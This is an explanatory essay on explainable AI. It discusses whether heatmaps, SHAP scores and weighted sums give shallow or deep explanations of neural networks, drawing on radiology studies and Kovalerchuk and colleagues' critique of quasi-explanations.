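# Explaining one black box with another: shallow and deep explanations of neural networks

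## Black boxes and the people who want them explained

A black box is a system whose outputs a person can see but whose workings they don't understand. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are black boxes to nearly everyone who uses them. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for explaining why a network gave a particular output. Many of these methods are themselves hard to understand. Some rely on calculus the user has never studied, and others use a second neural network to describe the first. Critics object that this explains one black box with another. They call the resulting explanations shallow because they only point to something, such as a patch of an image. A deep explanation would also show, in the user's own concepts, why that is the right thing to point to.

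### A flagged X-ray

In a typical case from hospital radiology, a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray, forms an opinion, and then switches on the software's findings. A network has flagged a suspected abnormality, and a colored overlay called a heatmap marks the parts of the image that counted most toward the flag. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists who use such software daily, along with 10 AI experts. The radiologists ranked heatmaps and confidence scores as the most useful things on the screen. But a heatmap only shows which parts of the image mattered, and some of the radiologists also wanted to know why the network had flagged an abnormality. "I'd trust it more if it could explain how it got to its answer," said one with 14 years of practice.

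A second method computes the colors on the map. One common choice, Grad-CAM, calculates how fast the network's score for a finding would change if certain numbers deep inside the network changed, then colors the regions where the effect is strongest. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedicalPatchNet* that reading such a map correctly requires a knowledge of gradients (those rates of change) that clinical staff aren't expected to have, and that an attractive map can give a false sense of understanding. They were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to say this. But *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of the 46 radiologists and trainees surveyed had no significant experience with machine learning. A doctor without that experience cannot follow the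 network or the method meant to explain it.

The second one starts to matter when she disagrees with the map. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of 520 findings with one network, and for 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time. When the map misses, the network may have relied on something irrelevant, which the map shows correctly. Wienholt and colleagues mention a network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small "L" and "R" labels that mark the patient's left and right side. Or the network may have relied on the diseased tissue, and Grad-CAM put the color in the wrong place. The doctor should distrust the network in the first case and the heatmap in the second, but she can't tell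 from the picture alone which case she is in.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ gives out

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is one more stored number, and f is the fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use that word for the whole list of numbers that a network holds at one point of its computation.

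Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The first layer of an X-ray classifier receives the brightness of every pixel, or 262,144 numbers for a 512 by 512 image. The last layer gives a score for each possible finding.

Developers show the network many examples, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn in this way to detect edges and basic shapes, while later layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each new input.

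A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models are among the hardest networks to explain, but researchers have also begun using them to produce explanations, for instance in natural language autoencoders, which put another model's activations into words.

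### Why reading the weights does not explain an output

A neuron might take the brightness of two neighboring pixels as inputs, with weights 2 and −2 and a bias b of zero. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the sum is 1.4 and the neuron outputs 1.4. If the pixels are swapped, the sum is −1.4 and the neuron outputs zero. Anyone can see from the weights that the neuron responds to a fragment of an edge, where the left pixel is brighter than the right.

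This stops working very quickly, because a neuron in the next layer has weights that refer to many such fragments, the layer after that combines those combinations, and real networks are large. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years to check a single classification. Gilpin and colleagues point out that a printout of all those numbers and operations would be a complete explanation, since it would let someone anticipate everything the network does. It would also be useless to any human being. They therefore judge explanations on both completeness and interpretability, and it is difficult to do well on both at once. An interpretable explanation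 must be simple enough to follow and use a vocabulary that means something to the user.

Developers usually have every weight on file, as Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation. Networks are hard to understand partly because of their size, but also because what one weight does depends on many others, and because what a network has learned to represent tends not to line up with individual weights or neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, reports that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Someone looking for a "tumor neuron" may therefore find one that also responds to something quite different. One hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons, though the review cautions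 that shared neurons do not prove this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, writes of large language models in general on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". This fairly describes how well whole models are understood, but it is a little strong, since the same page lists partial results, including the geometric structure behind a counting task.

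### The explainer and the thing explained

The X-ray case separates four things that discussions of explanation easily confuse. The network that flagged the scan is the target. Grad-CAM is the explainer, the method or model that produces an explanation of the target. The overlay is the explanation, and the radiologist is its reader. She can see the overlay without understanding either the explainer or the target. A computer scientist may know Grad-CAM's formula and still not know why this network gives this lung a high score.

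An explanation can also be clear to its reader but wrong about its target. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the target produced its output, and plausible if it only sounds right. Readers are bad at telling the two apart. Gilpin and colleagues pass on a warning that people favor simpler descriptions, so developers who rely on human ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

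In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) define an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to the people. They also notice that the usual definitions rest on the assumption that the concepts in an explanation need no further explanation. The complaint about explaining one black box with another is, in effect, that this assumption often fails, as it does when the explanation is a colored patch on a lung that needs explaining too.

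Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the flag on a patient's scan, while a global one covers the model's whole logic and every outcome it can reach. Most heatmaps are local, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap of one photograph might have highlighted the snow, but only by examining many photographs could someone see that the model had no better way of recognizing a wolf.

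All of this assumes that somebody tries to explain a network after it is finished. Zednik calls this solving the black box problem, and contrasts it with avoiding the problem by building a different sort of model from the start. A glass-box model's own structure shows how it predicts. The standard example is a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path from the first question to an answer reads as an "if these conditions hold, then this outcome" rule, so the path a case follows explains the prediction without a separate explainer.

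MedicalPatchNet, built by Wienholt and colleagues, falls somewhere in between. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately, and averages the scores, so each square's contribution is known exactly and Grad-CAM isn't needed to estimate it. It is almost as accurate as the ordinary version of the same network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, an ordinary neural network still scores each square. A radiologist can see exactly which squares counted toward "fluid around the lung" but not what in them looked like fluid.

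### Opaque to whom

Zednik takes his definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik reads as the steps or states they could cite to explain what the system did. On this definition, a system is a black box only relative to a person, and what would make it transparent depends on who that person is.

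Zednik's example is a bank's model for scoring loan applications. The teller who types in the data needs to know what format to use for the date of birth. The officer who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator needs to know whether a foreign birthplace raised the score, and the engineer who must then fix the model needs to know which internal variables to change. Giving the regulator the engineer's answer would leave the model just as opaque to the regulator.

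The hospital studies show the same thing on a smaller scale. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong found that radiologists stressed urgent findings and outputs that might mislead them, while AI experts put more weight on training data and the model's origins. Doctors also disagree with one another. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 86% of senior radiologists wanted explanations to use standardized radiological terms and classification systems, but no trainees chose that option. There were only about 14 senior radiologists, so the exact percentage means little, but the gap is striking. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated heatmaps the least effective technique they saw, while the radiologists in the interviews valued them.

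One can also overstate how much people need explanations. Of the 46 respondents Ketabi and colleagues surveyed, 42 called explainability necessary for trust. Yet most of the group also said they could still use a model without explanations in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. These answers are hard to reconcile. The respondents may be willing to use a tool they do not fully trust, as people often are, or they may have chosen "necessary" because it is an easy answer to give in a survey.

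### The question from 2020

The complaint in its present form comes from *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, a September 2020 book chapter by Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai. In section 2.5, on using black-box models to explain black-box models, they write that end users often see through such explanations very quickly because they leave a simple question unanswered, "Why is this the right explanation?" Their examples are a network that recognizes a boat, with a heatmap over the mast, and a radiologist who cannot match the highlighted pixels to a tumor. Tracing gradients back through the network tells a computer scientist how the method found those pixels, but it does not tell the radiologist, in medical terms, why they are the right ones. The same account can be "a deep explanation for the computer scientist, not for a radiologist",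 who gets a quasi-explanation, one in terms foreign to her field.

This is why a mathematics course would not be enough for her. Grad-CAM would no longer be a black box to her, but she still would not know what the network had found in that part of the lung, or whether it was a medical reason for the diagnosis.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues do not want researchers to give up on such methods. They call explaining one black box with another "an acceptable first step to deep explanation", so long as it is not the last. They call it an open question whether every black box explanation can be "expanded to a deep one", and do not argue either way. Much of the chapter presents General Line Coordinates, a family of methods Kovalerchuk had developed earlier for drawing data with many variables in two dimensions without losing information. They recommend these methods for building models that people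 can understand from the beginning. Because Kovalerchuk developed this alternative, a reader may want to discount some of their pessimism about heatmaps, though the complaint does not depend on the alternative.

Three questions need answers. The first is what is wrong with explaining one black box with another, given that people rely every day on instruments whose workings they could not describe. The second is what a better explanation would have to contain, and how anyone could check that a given explanation contains it. The third, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues left open, is whether this better kind of explanation is always available. That may well depend on the reader, since an explanation that is deep for one person can be shallow for another.

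## Explained, explainable and quasi-explained models

Kovalerchuk and colleagues define their terms by how an expert in the field, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, understands a model.

- A model is explained if the expert accepts it both because it is accurate enough and because it fits the field's knowledge, theory or reasoning, "which is beyond a given dataset".
- A model is explainable if the expert understands its content and knows how to apply it to new cases, but does not yet see it as causal or as consistent with that knowledge.
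- A model is quasi-explainable if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the field. Their examples of foreign terms include distances, weights and hidden layers (the layers between a network's input and its output).

They illustrate the gap between explainable and explained with the rule that if x₁ is above 5, x₂ is below 7 and x₃ is above 10, then the case belongs to class 1. Suppose the three quantities are blood values from tests that a doctor orders every week, and class 1 is a disease. She can apply the rule without help, and it may have been right about thousands of patients, but she may still not know why these values go with the disease. If a physiologist later found the mechanism, the model would become explained, even though the rule stayed the same.

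Kepler's laws of planetary motion were in this position for decades. Under the third law, from 1619, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years, which matches observation. Astronomers could understand and use the law, but no accepted theory implied it until Newton derived it from gravitation in 1687.

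Kovalerchuk and colleagues also define an explainable model more briefly as one that uses only domain terms. This is not equivalent to their longer definition, because on their account domain terms are necessary but not enough. A decision tree with hundreds of questions may use only ordinary medical words, yet they concede that nobody could meaningfully follow a branch with 50 conditions. They suggest coarser wording for such cases. If x₁ and x₃ are an object's width and length and x₂ is its weight, the rule above might become "large, light objects, like buckets, belong to class 1".

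### The case against weighted sums

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject, as a general rule, the claim often made in textbooks that such models are the easiest to interpret. They accept it more readily when all the inputs measure the same thing, such as temperature at different times. Medical inputs are usually a mixture of measurements such as blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature, and doctors have no concept of blood pressure plus temperature. They argue that if the sum is meaningless, so is the claim that one input is twice as important as another because its weight is twice as large.

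In *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) repeat the argument Kovalerchuk made three years earlier. They imagine a model that diagnoses cancer whenever 0.3 times a tumor's size, plus 0.4 times a measure of its shape, plus 0.5 times its percentage growth, exceeds 10. They ask whether anyone would have surgery because of that sum, even if the model had been right every time. They write that three apples and four oranges add up to seven only if someone has the concept of fruit, and that a concept covering both blood pressure and temperature is much harder to find.

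Their most precise argument concerns units. Take a classifier that computes

F = 2x₁ + x₂ − 10,

where x₁ is an object's length in meters and x₂ its mass in kilograms, and puts the object in class 1 if F is above zero. An object 3 meters long with a mass of 5 kilograms scores 6 + 5 − 10 = 1, so it belongs to class 1. Now measure length in decimeters. The same object is 30 decimeters long, and the formula must become

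F = 0.2x₁ + x₂ − 10,

which again gives 6 + 5 − 10 = 1. Every object keeps its score and its class. But length had twice the weight of mass in the first formula, and mass has five times the weight of length in the second. Someone who reads importance off the weights will reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier, depending on the ruler.

This is a good argument against comparing raw weights, but it is weaker against the weighted sum itself, because weights have units too. The 2 in the first formula means 2 kilograms per meter, so one more meter of length has the same effect on the score as 2 more kilograms. The 0.2 in the second formula is the same rate per decimeter. The formula therefore converts lengths into kilograms before adding them, so all the terms in the sum have the same unit. A doctor may still ask why a degree of fever should count as much as a fixed amount of blood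 pressure, and often nobody can tell her. In that case the model is unexplained, as Kepler's laws were before Newton, which is a different fault from using foreign terms.

Linear models can also mislead when the true relationship is curved. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion et al., 2019) simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When the relationship was even moderately curved, a linear model gave weight to measurements that had no bearing on the outcome. The weights correctly described the model, but a doctor who used them to judge what affects health would have drawn false conclusions.

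### A staircase of rules

Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose translating a linear model into logical rules. In the example, a straight line from 10 kilograms at zero length to zero kilograms at 5 meters separates the classes. They replace the line with a staircase and turn each step into a rule, such as "if the length is between 3 and 4 meters and the mass is above 4 kilograms, then class 1". Such rules use every measurement in its own units. *Explainable Mixed Data Representation and Lossless Visualization Toolkit for Knowledge Discovery* (2022), another paper from Kovalerchuk's group, defends them because they combine unlike measurements only with a logical "and", not with arithmetic.

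Approximating the formula with rules of this kind requires more rules or loses accuracy. An object 3.9 meters long with a mass of 3 kilograms scores 0.8 on the original formula and belongs to class 1, but the rule just given misses it. With five steps of this kind, the staircase disagrees with the line over 10% of the area from zero to 5 meters and zero to 10 kilograms. Reducing that to 1% takes 50 steps. The number of steps grows rapidly with more inputs. With nine inputs divided into ten intervals each, a full staircase needs 100 million steps, one for every combination of intervals across eight of the inputs.

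Kovalerchuk and colleagues answer that nobody has to store all these rules, since software can generate the one that applies to each case. The doctor then sees only one rule out of a very large number. The researchers suggest that users check the rules for a random sample of cases, which would help, but a sample can easily miss a bad rule that rarely applies.

Real data also fill only a small part of the space, so fewer rules may be enough. Huber and colleagues tried this with a 98.1% accurate linear classifier for 683 breast cancer cases, each with nine measurements. They matched its decisions with 26 blocks, which are rules that set a lower and an upper limit for every measurement. That is a manageable number, but 13 of the blocks contain a single case. They needed 45 blocks for a set of radar readings, and 27 of those contain a single case, always one that the linear classifier had got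 wrong. A rule that covers one patient does little more than describe that patient. The blocks also match the classifier only on the cases on file, and a new patient may fall outside all of them.

Rules don't settle which input matters more either. Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider a step 10 meters long and 50 kilograms high. If differences under 2 meters or 5 kilograms are too small to matter, the step spans 5 units of length and 10 of mass. If the cutoff for mass is 25 kilograms instead, the step spans only 2 units of mass, and the ranking reverses. They acknowledge that an expert has to choose these cutoffs. The ranking therefore still depends on a choice of scale, as it did with the weights, although an expert's judgment about which differences matter is surely a better basis than the units of measurement.

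### Contributions measured from an average

Statisticians have a simpler remedy. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, agrees that raw coefficients are no guide to importance, because they depend on the units. He looks instead at each input's contribution relative to the average case,

w(x − mean),

where w is the weight. If the average object is 2 meters long, the 3-meter object's length contributes 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. In decimeters it contributes 0.2 × (30 − 20) = 2. The units cancel.

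All the contributions are also in the units of the prediction. One of Rousseeuw's models predicts how many gallons of fuel a car uses per mile. Raising a car's weight from the average of 1,562 kilograms to 2,000 adds about 0.005 gallons per mile, and replacing a diesel engine with a petrol one adds 0.008. Weight and engine type are different kinds of input, but the model adds only their effects on fuel use, so a driver can understand every term. Kovalerchuk and colleagues write that a sum of unlike attributes is "definitely not a deep explanation". That is too strong, at least for this model, because the sum gets its meaning from the output rather than the inputs.

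Classifiers are harder to defend in this way. Rousseeuw also analyzes a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its terms add up to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. He labels the total with ordinary probabilities, but the separate terms stay on the logarithmic scale, which is probably unfamiliar to most loan officers.

A contribution also depends on which group's average it is measured from. If the average object were 4 meters long, the same 3-meter object would get −2 for its length. Related inputs cause another problem. Rousseeuw replaces two inputs of the loan model, the number of months and the number of clients responsible for the loan, with their sum and their difference. Every prediction stays the same, but the two new inputs rise and fall together almost perfectly, so their contributions become large and opposite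 and partly cancel. The same predictions can therefore have two very different explanations, both arithmetically correct.

### What the numbers in an additive score mean

Most modern models are nonlinear, but a popular family of methods still describes their individual predictions as sums. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives every input a score for its part in one prediction. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and each score is the input's weight times its difference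 from its mean.

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues presented TreeExplainer, which computes these scores exactly for models made of many decision trees. They stress that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the model's output. An input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are. An absent input gets no score, a property they call trivial.

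Kovalerchuk and colleagues object to an explanation shown in the TreeExplainer paper, in which a predicted mortality of 4 is the sum of scores for four named features, 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. They write that a doctor who receives only these numbers has a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction. She does not know why she should accept the numbers, what they mean in medicine, or why it makes sense to add them.

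Lundberg and colleagues trained their mortality model with a Cox regression objective, a standard tool of medical statistics, so its raw output is the logarithm of a relative death rate. If the numbers in the diagram are on that scale, a score of 2.5 multiplies the death rate by about 12, and a score of −2 divides it by about 7. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying risks, and doctors are used to hearing that something doubles a risk, so the sum makes medical sense to them if they know the scale.

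It is harder to say why the doctor should accept these four numbers. If credit is to be divided into one number per feature, the three properties justify using SHAP to divide it, but they don't show that a patient's risk can be divided that way. In the same mortality model, the amount that a blood pressure reading of 180 adds to the predicted risk depends on age, and high pressure that starts early adds more. The single score for blood pressure combines its own effect with the part that depends on age, and the doctor can't separate them. Lundberg and colleagues knew this and added a second set of scores for pairs of features.

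They also plotted the scores of all 14,407 people in their data, which covered 79 features. In the plot for systolic blood pressure, risk began to climb at the level that earlier medical research had found. A doctor can check that against what she already knows, as the definition of an explained model requires. So the objection is fair when the method gives only a row of four numbers, but much weaker when it also gives a scale and a plot of many patients.

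### When a foreign term becomes a domain term

A quantity can belong to the vocabulary of medicine even if it is a sum of unlike measurements. The Apgar score is the clearest case. Shortly after a birth, a doctor or midwife rates the baby from 0 to 2 on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color, and adds up the five ratings. No theory of physiology treats heart rate and skin color as amounts of the same thing. Yet "an Apgar of 9" is ordinary medical language, and delivery room staff know roughly how to respond to a score of 3.

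Kovalerchuk and colleagues could reply that the signs are rated first, and that points out of two are the "fruit" that makes them addable. This is reasonable, but it means that people can build a meaningful sum out of unlike things, and it leaves little of the objection to other sums whose terms share a scale. Their own examples contain such quantities. They ask what a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure could mean, but doctors routinely add a third of the systolic reading to two thirds of the diastolic to estimate average pressure in the arteries. Huber and colleagues give 5 times blood pressure plus 3 times temperature plus 7 times body mass index as an example of a meaningless formula. Yet body mass index is itself a mass divided by the square of a height, and it is familiar because doctors have used it for years.

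Foreignness, then, depends on the reader, as opacity does. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) likewise ties understanding to the reader's background knowledge and treats it as a matter of degree. Foreignness also changes with time, and the 2020 definition allows for this by excluding terms that have no meaning in the domain "yet". A quasi-explanation can therefore become an explanation without any change to the model or the method, because its readers have learned more.

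The risk is that a term can become familiar without becoming informative. A term belongs to a domain when its users can draw the right conclusions from it. The Apgar score meets this standard because clinicians learned at which scores babies tend to need help. If a hospital printed SHAP scores on every report, its doctors could get used to them and still not know what a score of 2.5 implies for a patient.

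### Where experts know little, or are wrong

To count as explained, a model must also fit what is already known in its field, and in some fields that is very little. Kovalerchuk and colleagues raise this problem with the example of predicting a new movie's rating, but do not solve it. A model that uses the director, the genre and the budget has no terms from outside the field. But there is hardly any theory of movie ratings for it to agree with, so on a strict reading it can never count as explained, however accurate it is. On a loose reading almost any model would pass, because people can think of a plausible reason for nearly any pattern in movie ratings. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also ask what happens in fields where experts contradict one another. Under the definition, a model in such a field is explained for the experts whose views it fits and only explainable for the rest.

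Domain knowledge can also be mistaken. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many physicians rejected his conclusion, partly because it did not fit the medical theories of the time. Under the 2020 definitions alone, his finding would have counted as explainable, accurate and not yet explained, which is a fair description, and a hospital could still have acted on it.

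Requiring a model or a method to agree with experts causes problems. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe earlier work in which a radiologist wrote diagnostic rules in words such as "large", a program derived rules from data, and the expert compared the two sets to confirm or reject the program's. They also write that an explanation method has failed its evaluation if nobody can match the features it highlights with human expertise and intuition. But if a network found a real sign of disease that no radiologist knew about, and a heatmap correctly marked it, the method would fail despite being right. It would be safer to treat disagreement with experts as a reason to investigate, since the network, the explanation or the experts might be wrong.

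### Vocabulary, method and faithfulness

When Kovalerchuk and colleagues complain that one black box is explaining another, they are objecting to two things. The first is the explanation's vocabulary, which consists of pixels, weights or scores, while the reader thinks in terms of tumors. The second is the method, because the reader doesn't understand the procedure that produced the explanation. Heatmaps usually have both problems, so the two are easy to confuse.

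These two problems can occur separately. One of the heatmap methods that Kovalerchuk and colleagues list is to cover part of the image and see how much the network's output changes. A radiologist can easily understand that procedure, but the heatmap still doesn't explain the output in her vocabulary. Conversely, a language model might tell her that the network flagged "a nodule with an irregular border". She would understand the sentence, but not how the language model produced it.

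Neither complaint is about whether the explanation is faithful. Kovalerchuk and colleagues warn that a decision tree fitted to a network's answers may go wrong on cases unlike those it was fitted to, but none of their three definitions mentions faithfulness. This is probably because the definitions suit glass-box models, where the model is its own explanation and so cannot be unfaithful in the way a separate explainer can.

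Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, go to the other extreme and make accuracy decisive. They argue that an account that correctly shows how an output came about is an explanation, whether or not anyone can follow it. If someone replaces one law in a scientific explanation with ten smaller laws that together imply it, the conclusion still follows, but the explanation is harder to understand. In their view, what people want from a network is usually an interpretation, a second explanation derived from the first that is easier to understand. An accurate quasi-explanation would therefore be an explanation that still needs interpreting. This view has the advantage of separating truth from intelligibility, but it offers little help to a radiologist who must make a decision soon and can't follow the explanation.

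The table is written for a radiologist with no training in machine learning. Here, a circuit diagram is a chart showing which parts of a network feed into which others, and how strongly.

| What she receives | Is it in terms she knows? | Does she understand the method behind it? | Is it true of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent sentence, written by a language model, that gives the wrong reason | Yes | No | No |
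| An accurate circuit diagram | No | No | Yes |
| A heatmap | Partly: she knows the place, but not what the network found there | No | Sometimes |
| A report that the network's score fell when software covered one patch | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Yes, as a report of that one test |

An explanation may pass all three tests and still leave the model unexplained in the 2020 sense. As mentioned earlier, some pneumonia detections came from the "L" and "R" labels on the X-ray. An engineer could demonstrate this by erasing the labels and running the network again. The radiologist would understand the statement and the demonstration, and the statement would be true. But she would reject the model because she would now know that it relied on labels that have nothing to do with pneumonia. The model would therefore not be "explained" as Kovalerchuk and colleagues define the term, since their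 definition depends on whether a model deserves acceptance.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check because, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, there is usually no independent record of the right explanation to compare with the one a method produces. They recommend checking whether several methods agree, but only after each has been shown to give consistent explanations in related cases, since methods can agree and all be wrong. They also insist on a distinction that the 2020 definitions blur, between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. A heatmap that a radiologist finds medically convincing is evidence about the patient's lung, but it is much weaker evidence about the network, which may have reached the same diagnosis by another route.

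## Heatmaps and the missing concept of a mast

Most people who look at a heatmap don't know how software produced it. This is the easier problem to fix, because a little arithmetic is enough to show how the main kinds of heatmap work. Take a network with a single neuron and three inputs, which computes

f = max(0, 3a − 2b + c).

The "max" turns a negative sum into zero. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the sum is 3 − 1 + 1, so the output is 3. The inputs could be the brightness of three pixels, and the output the network's score for "boat".

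### How to score a pixel

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. Here the gradient is 3 for a, −2 for b and 1 for c. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the current output, so many methods multiply it by the input. The scores are then 3 × 1 = 3 for a, −2 × 0.5 = −1 for b, and 1 × 1 = 1 for c, which add up to the output, 3. On a heatmap, a would be bright, c would be faint, and b would appear in the color used for evidence against a boat.

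Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output. It divides each neuron's score among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each one added to the sum, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the example, the inputs added 3, −1 and 1 to a total of 3, so their shares are also 3, −1 and 1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that the basic version of this method matches gradient times input in networks made of such neurons, provided the neurons add no constant to their sums. Other versions use different rules to divide the score and produce different maps.

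A heatmap can also be made without calculus, by covering parts of the picture and rerunning the network. In the example, setting a to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, setting b to zero raises it to 4, and setting c to zero lowers it to 2, so the scores are again 3, −1 and 1.

The methods can disagree even on a network this small. If b is 1 instead of 0.5, the output is 2. Gradient times input still scores a at 3, but covering a lowers the output by only 2, because the output cannot go below zero. The result of covering a pixel also depends on what replaces it. In the original example, replacing a with gray (0.5) lowers the output by 1.5, half as much as replacing it with black. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covers regions with a blurred copy of the same image, so that the altered picture is still a fairly natural input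 for the network.

Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer instead of from the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds the results, and keeps the positive part. The overlay is a soft blob and not an outline because the grids are coarse. For example, one of the networks in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reduces a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray to 10 by 10 grids.

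### What the viewer adds

A radiologist could learn all of this in an afternoon and still have the other problem, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues explain with a photograph of a boat. The network identifies the boat correctly, and the heatmap highlights a group of pixels. A viewer sees that the pixels form a mast and concludes that the network recognized the boat by its mast. But the heatmap holds only a number for each pixel. The viewer recognized the shape, knew how a mast differs from other objects, and knew that masts belong to boats.

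When a heatmap highlights a boat's mast, it is easy to overlook that the viewer supplies the concept of a mast, because everyone can. A radiologist who can't match the highlighted pixels with a tumor, or with anything else she knows, gets no explanation from them. She may even conclude that they don't show a tumor.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A heatmap gives each pixel a number and nothing more.
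2. A conceptual explanation names what the pixels show and connects it with the output, as in "this is a mast, and masts belong to boats".
3. A heatmap therefore becomes a conceptual explanation only when a viewer adds the name and the connection.
4. An account of how the method derived the pixels adds neither of these, so it does not show the viewer why they are the right ones.
5. So a heatmap is shallow by itself, and it explains nothing to a viewer who can't recognize what it marks.

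The weak point is that "right" has two meanings. Pixels can be right because the network relied on them or because they are evidence of a boat. An engineer's account of the gradients has some bearing on whether the network relied on them, but not on whether a bright patch in a lung is a tumor, which is what the radiologist wants to know.

People often explain things by pointing. When a doctor taps a spot on a colleague's screen, the colleague understands without words because she has learned the same concepts, and she can ask a question if she is unsure. We can't assume that a network shares our concepts. It might respond to any thin vertical line against the sky, and its heatmap for this boat would look the same as if it recognized masts.

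Schuster and Boge likewise hold that such methods generally need background knowledge before they provide explanations in the proper sense. A viewer's background knowledge can also be wrong for the network in question. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used image networks to predict people's judgments of how authentic pictures were. Networks from one family, VGG, did this mainly by tracking image quality. A viewer of their heatmaps would naturally have taken the marked regions for signs of authenticity.

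### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Adding a concept to a heatmap is useful only if the heatmap depends on the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether it does. They replaced the learned weights of a trained classifier of everyday objects with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the network in 17 steps, and redrew the heatmaps after each step. A method that describes what the network has learned should produce very different maps once the learned weights have been replaced.

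Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back through the network and discards the negative ones, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from both hardly changed even when every weight was random. They still showed the outline of the bird in the test picture, although the network could no longer recognize anything. A second test, which compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, gave similar results.

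The researchers also ran an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its pictures looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. Gradient times input can preserve an outline simply because the product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the gradient. A white digit on a black background therefore shows through even if the gradients are random. In such cases the maps before and after looked alike, but their signed scores were almost uncorrelated, which people judging the maps by eye would have missed.

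Later researchers found problems with the test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they built images containing more than one object and made the label depend on only one of them, so they knew which object a correct map should mark. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, as did plain gradients.

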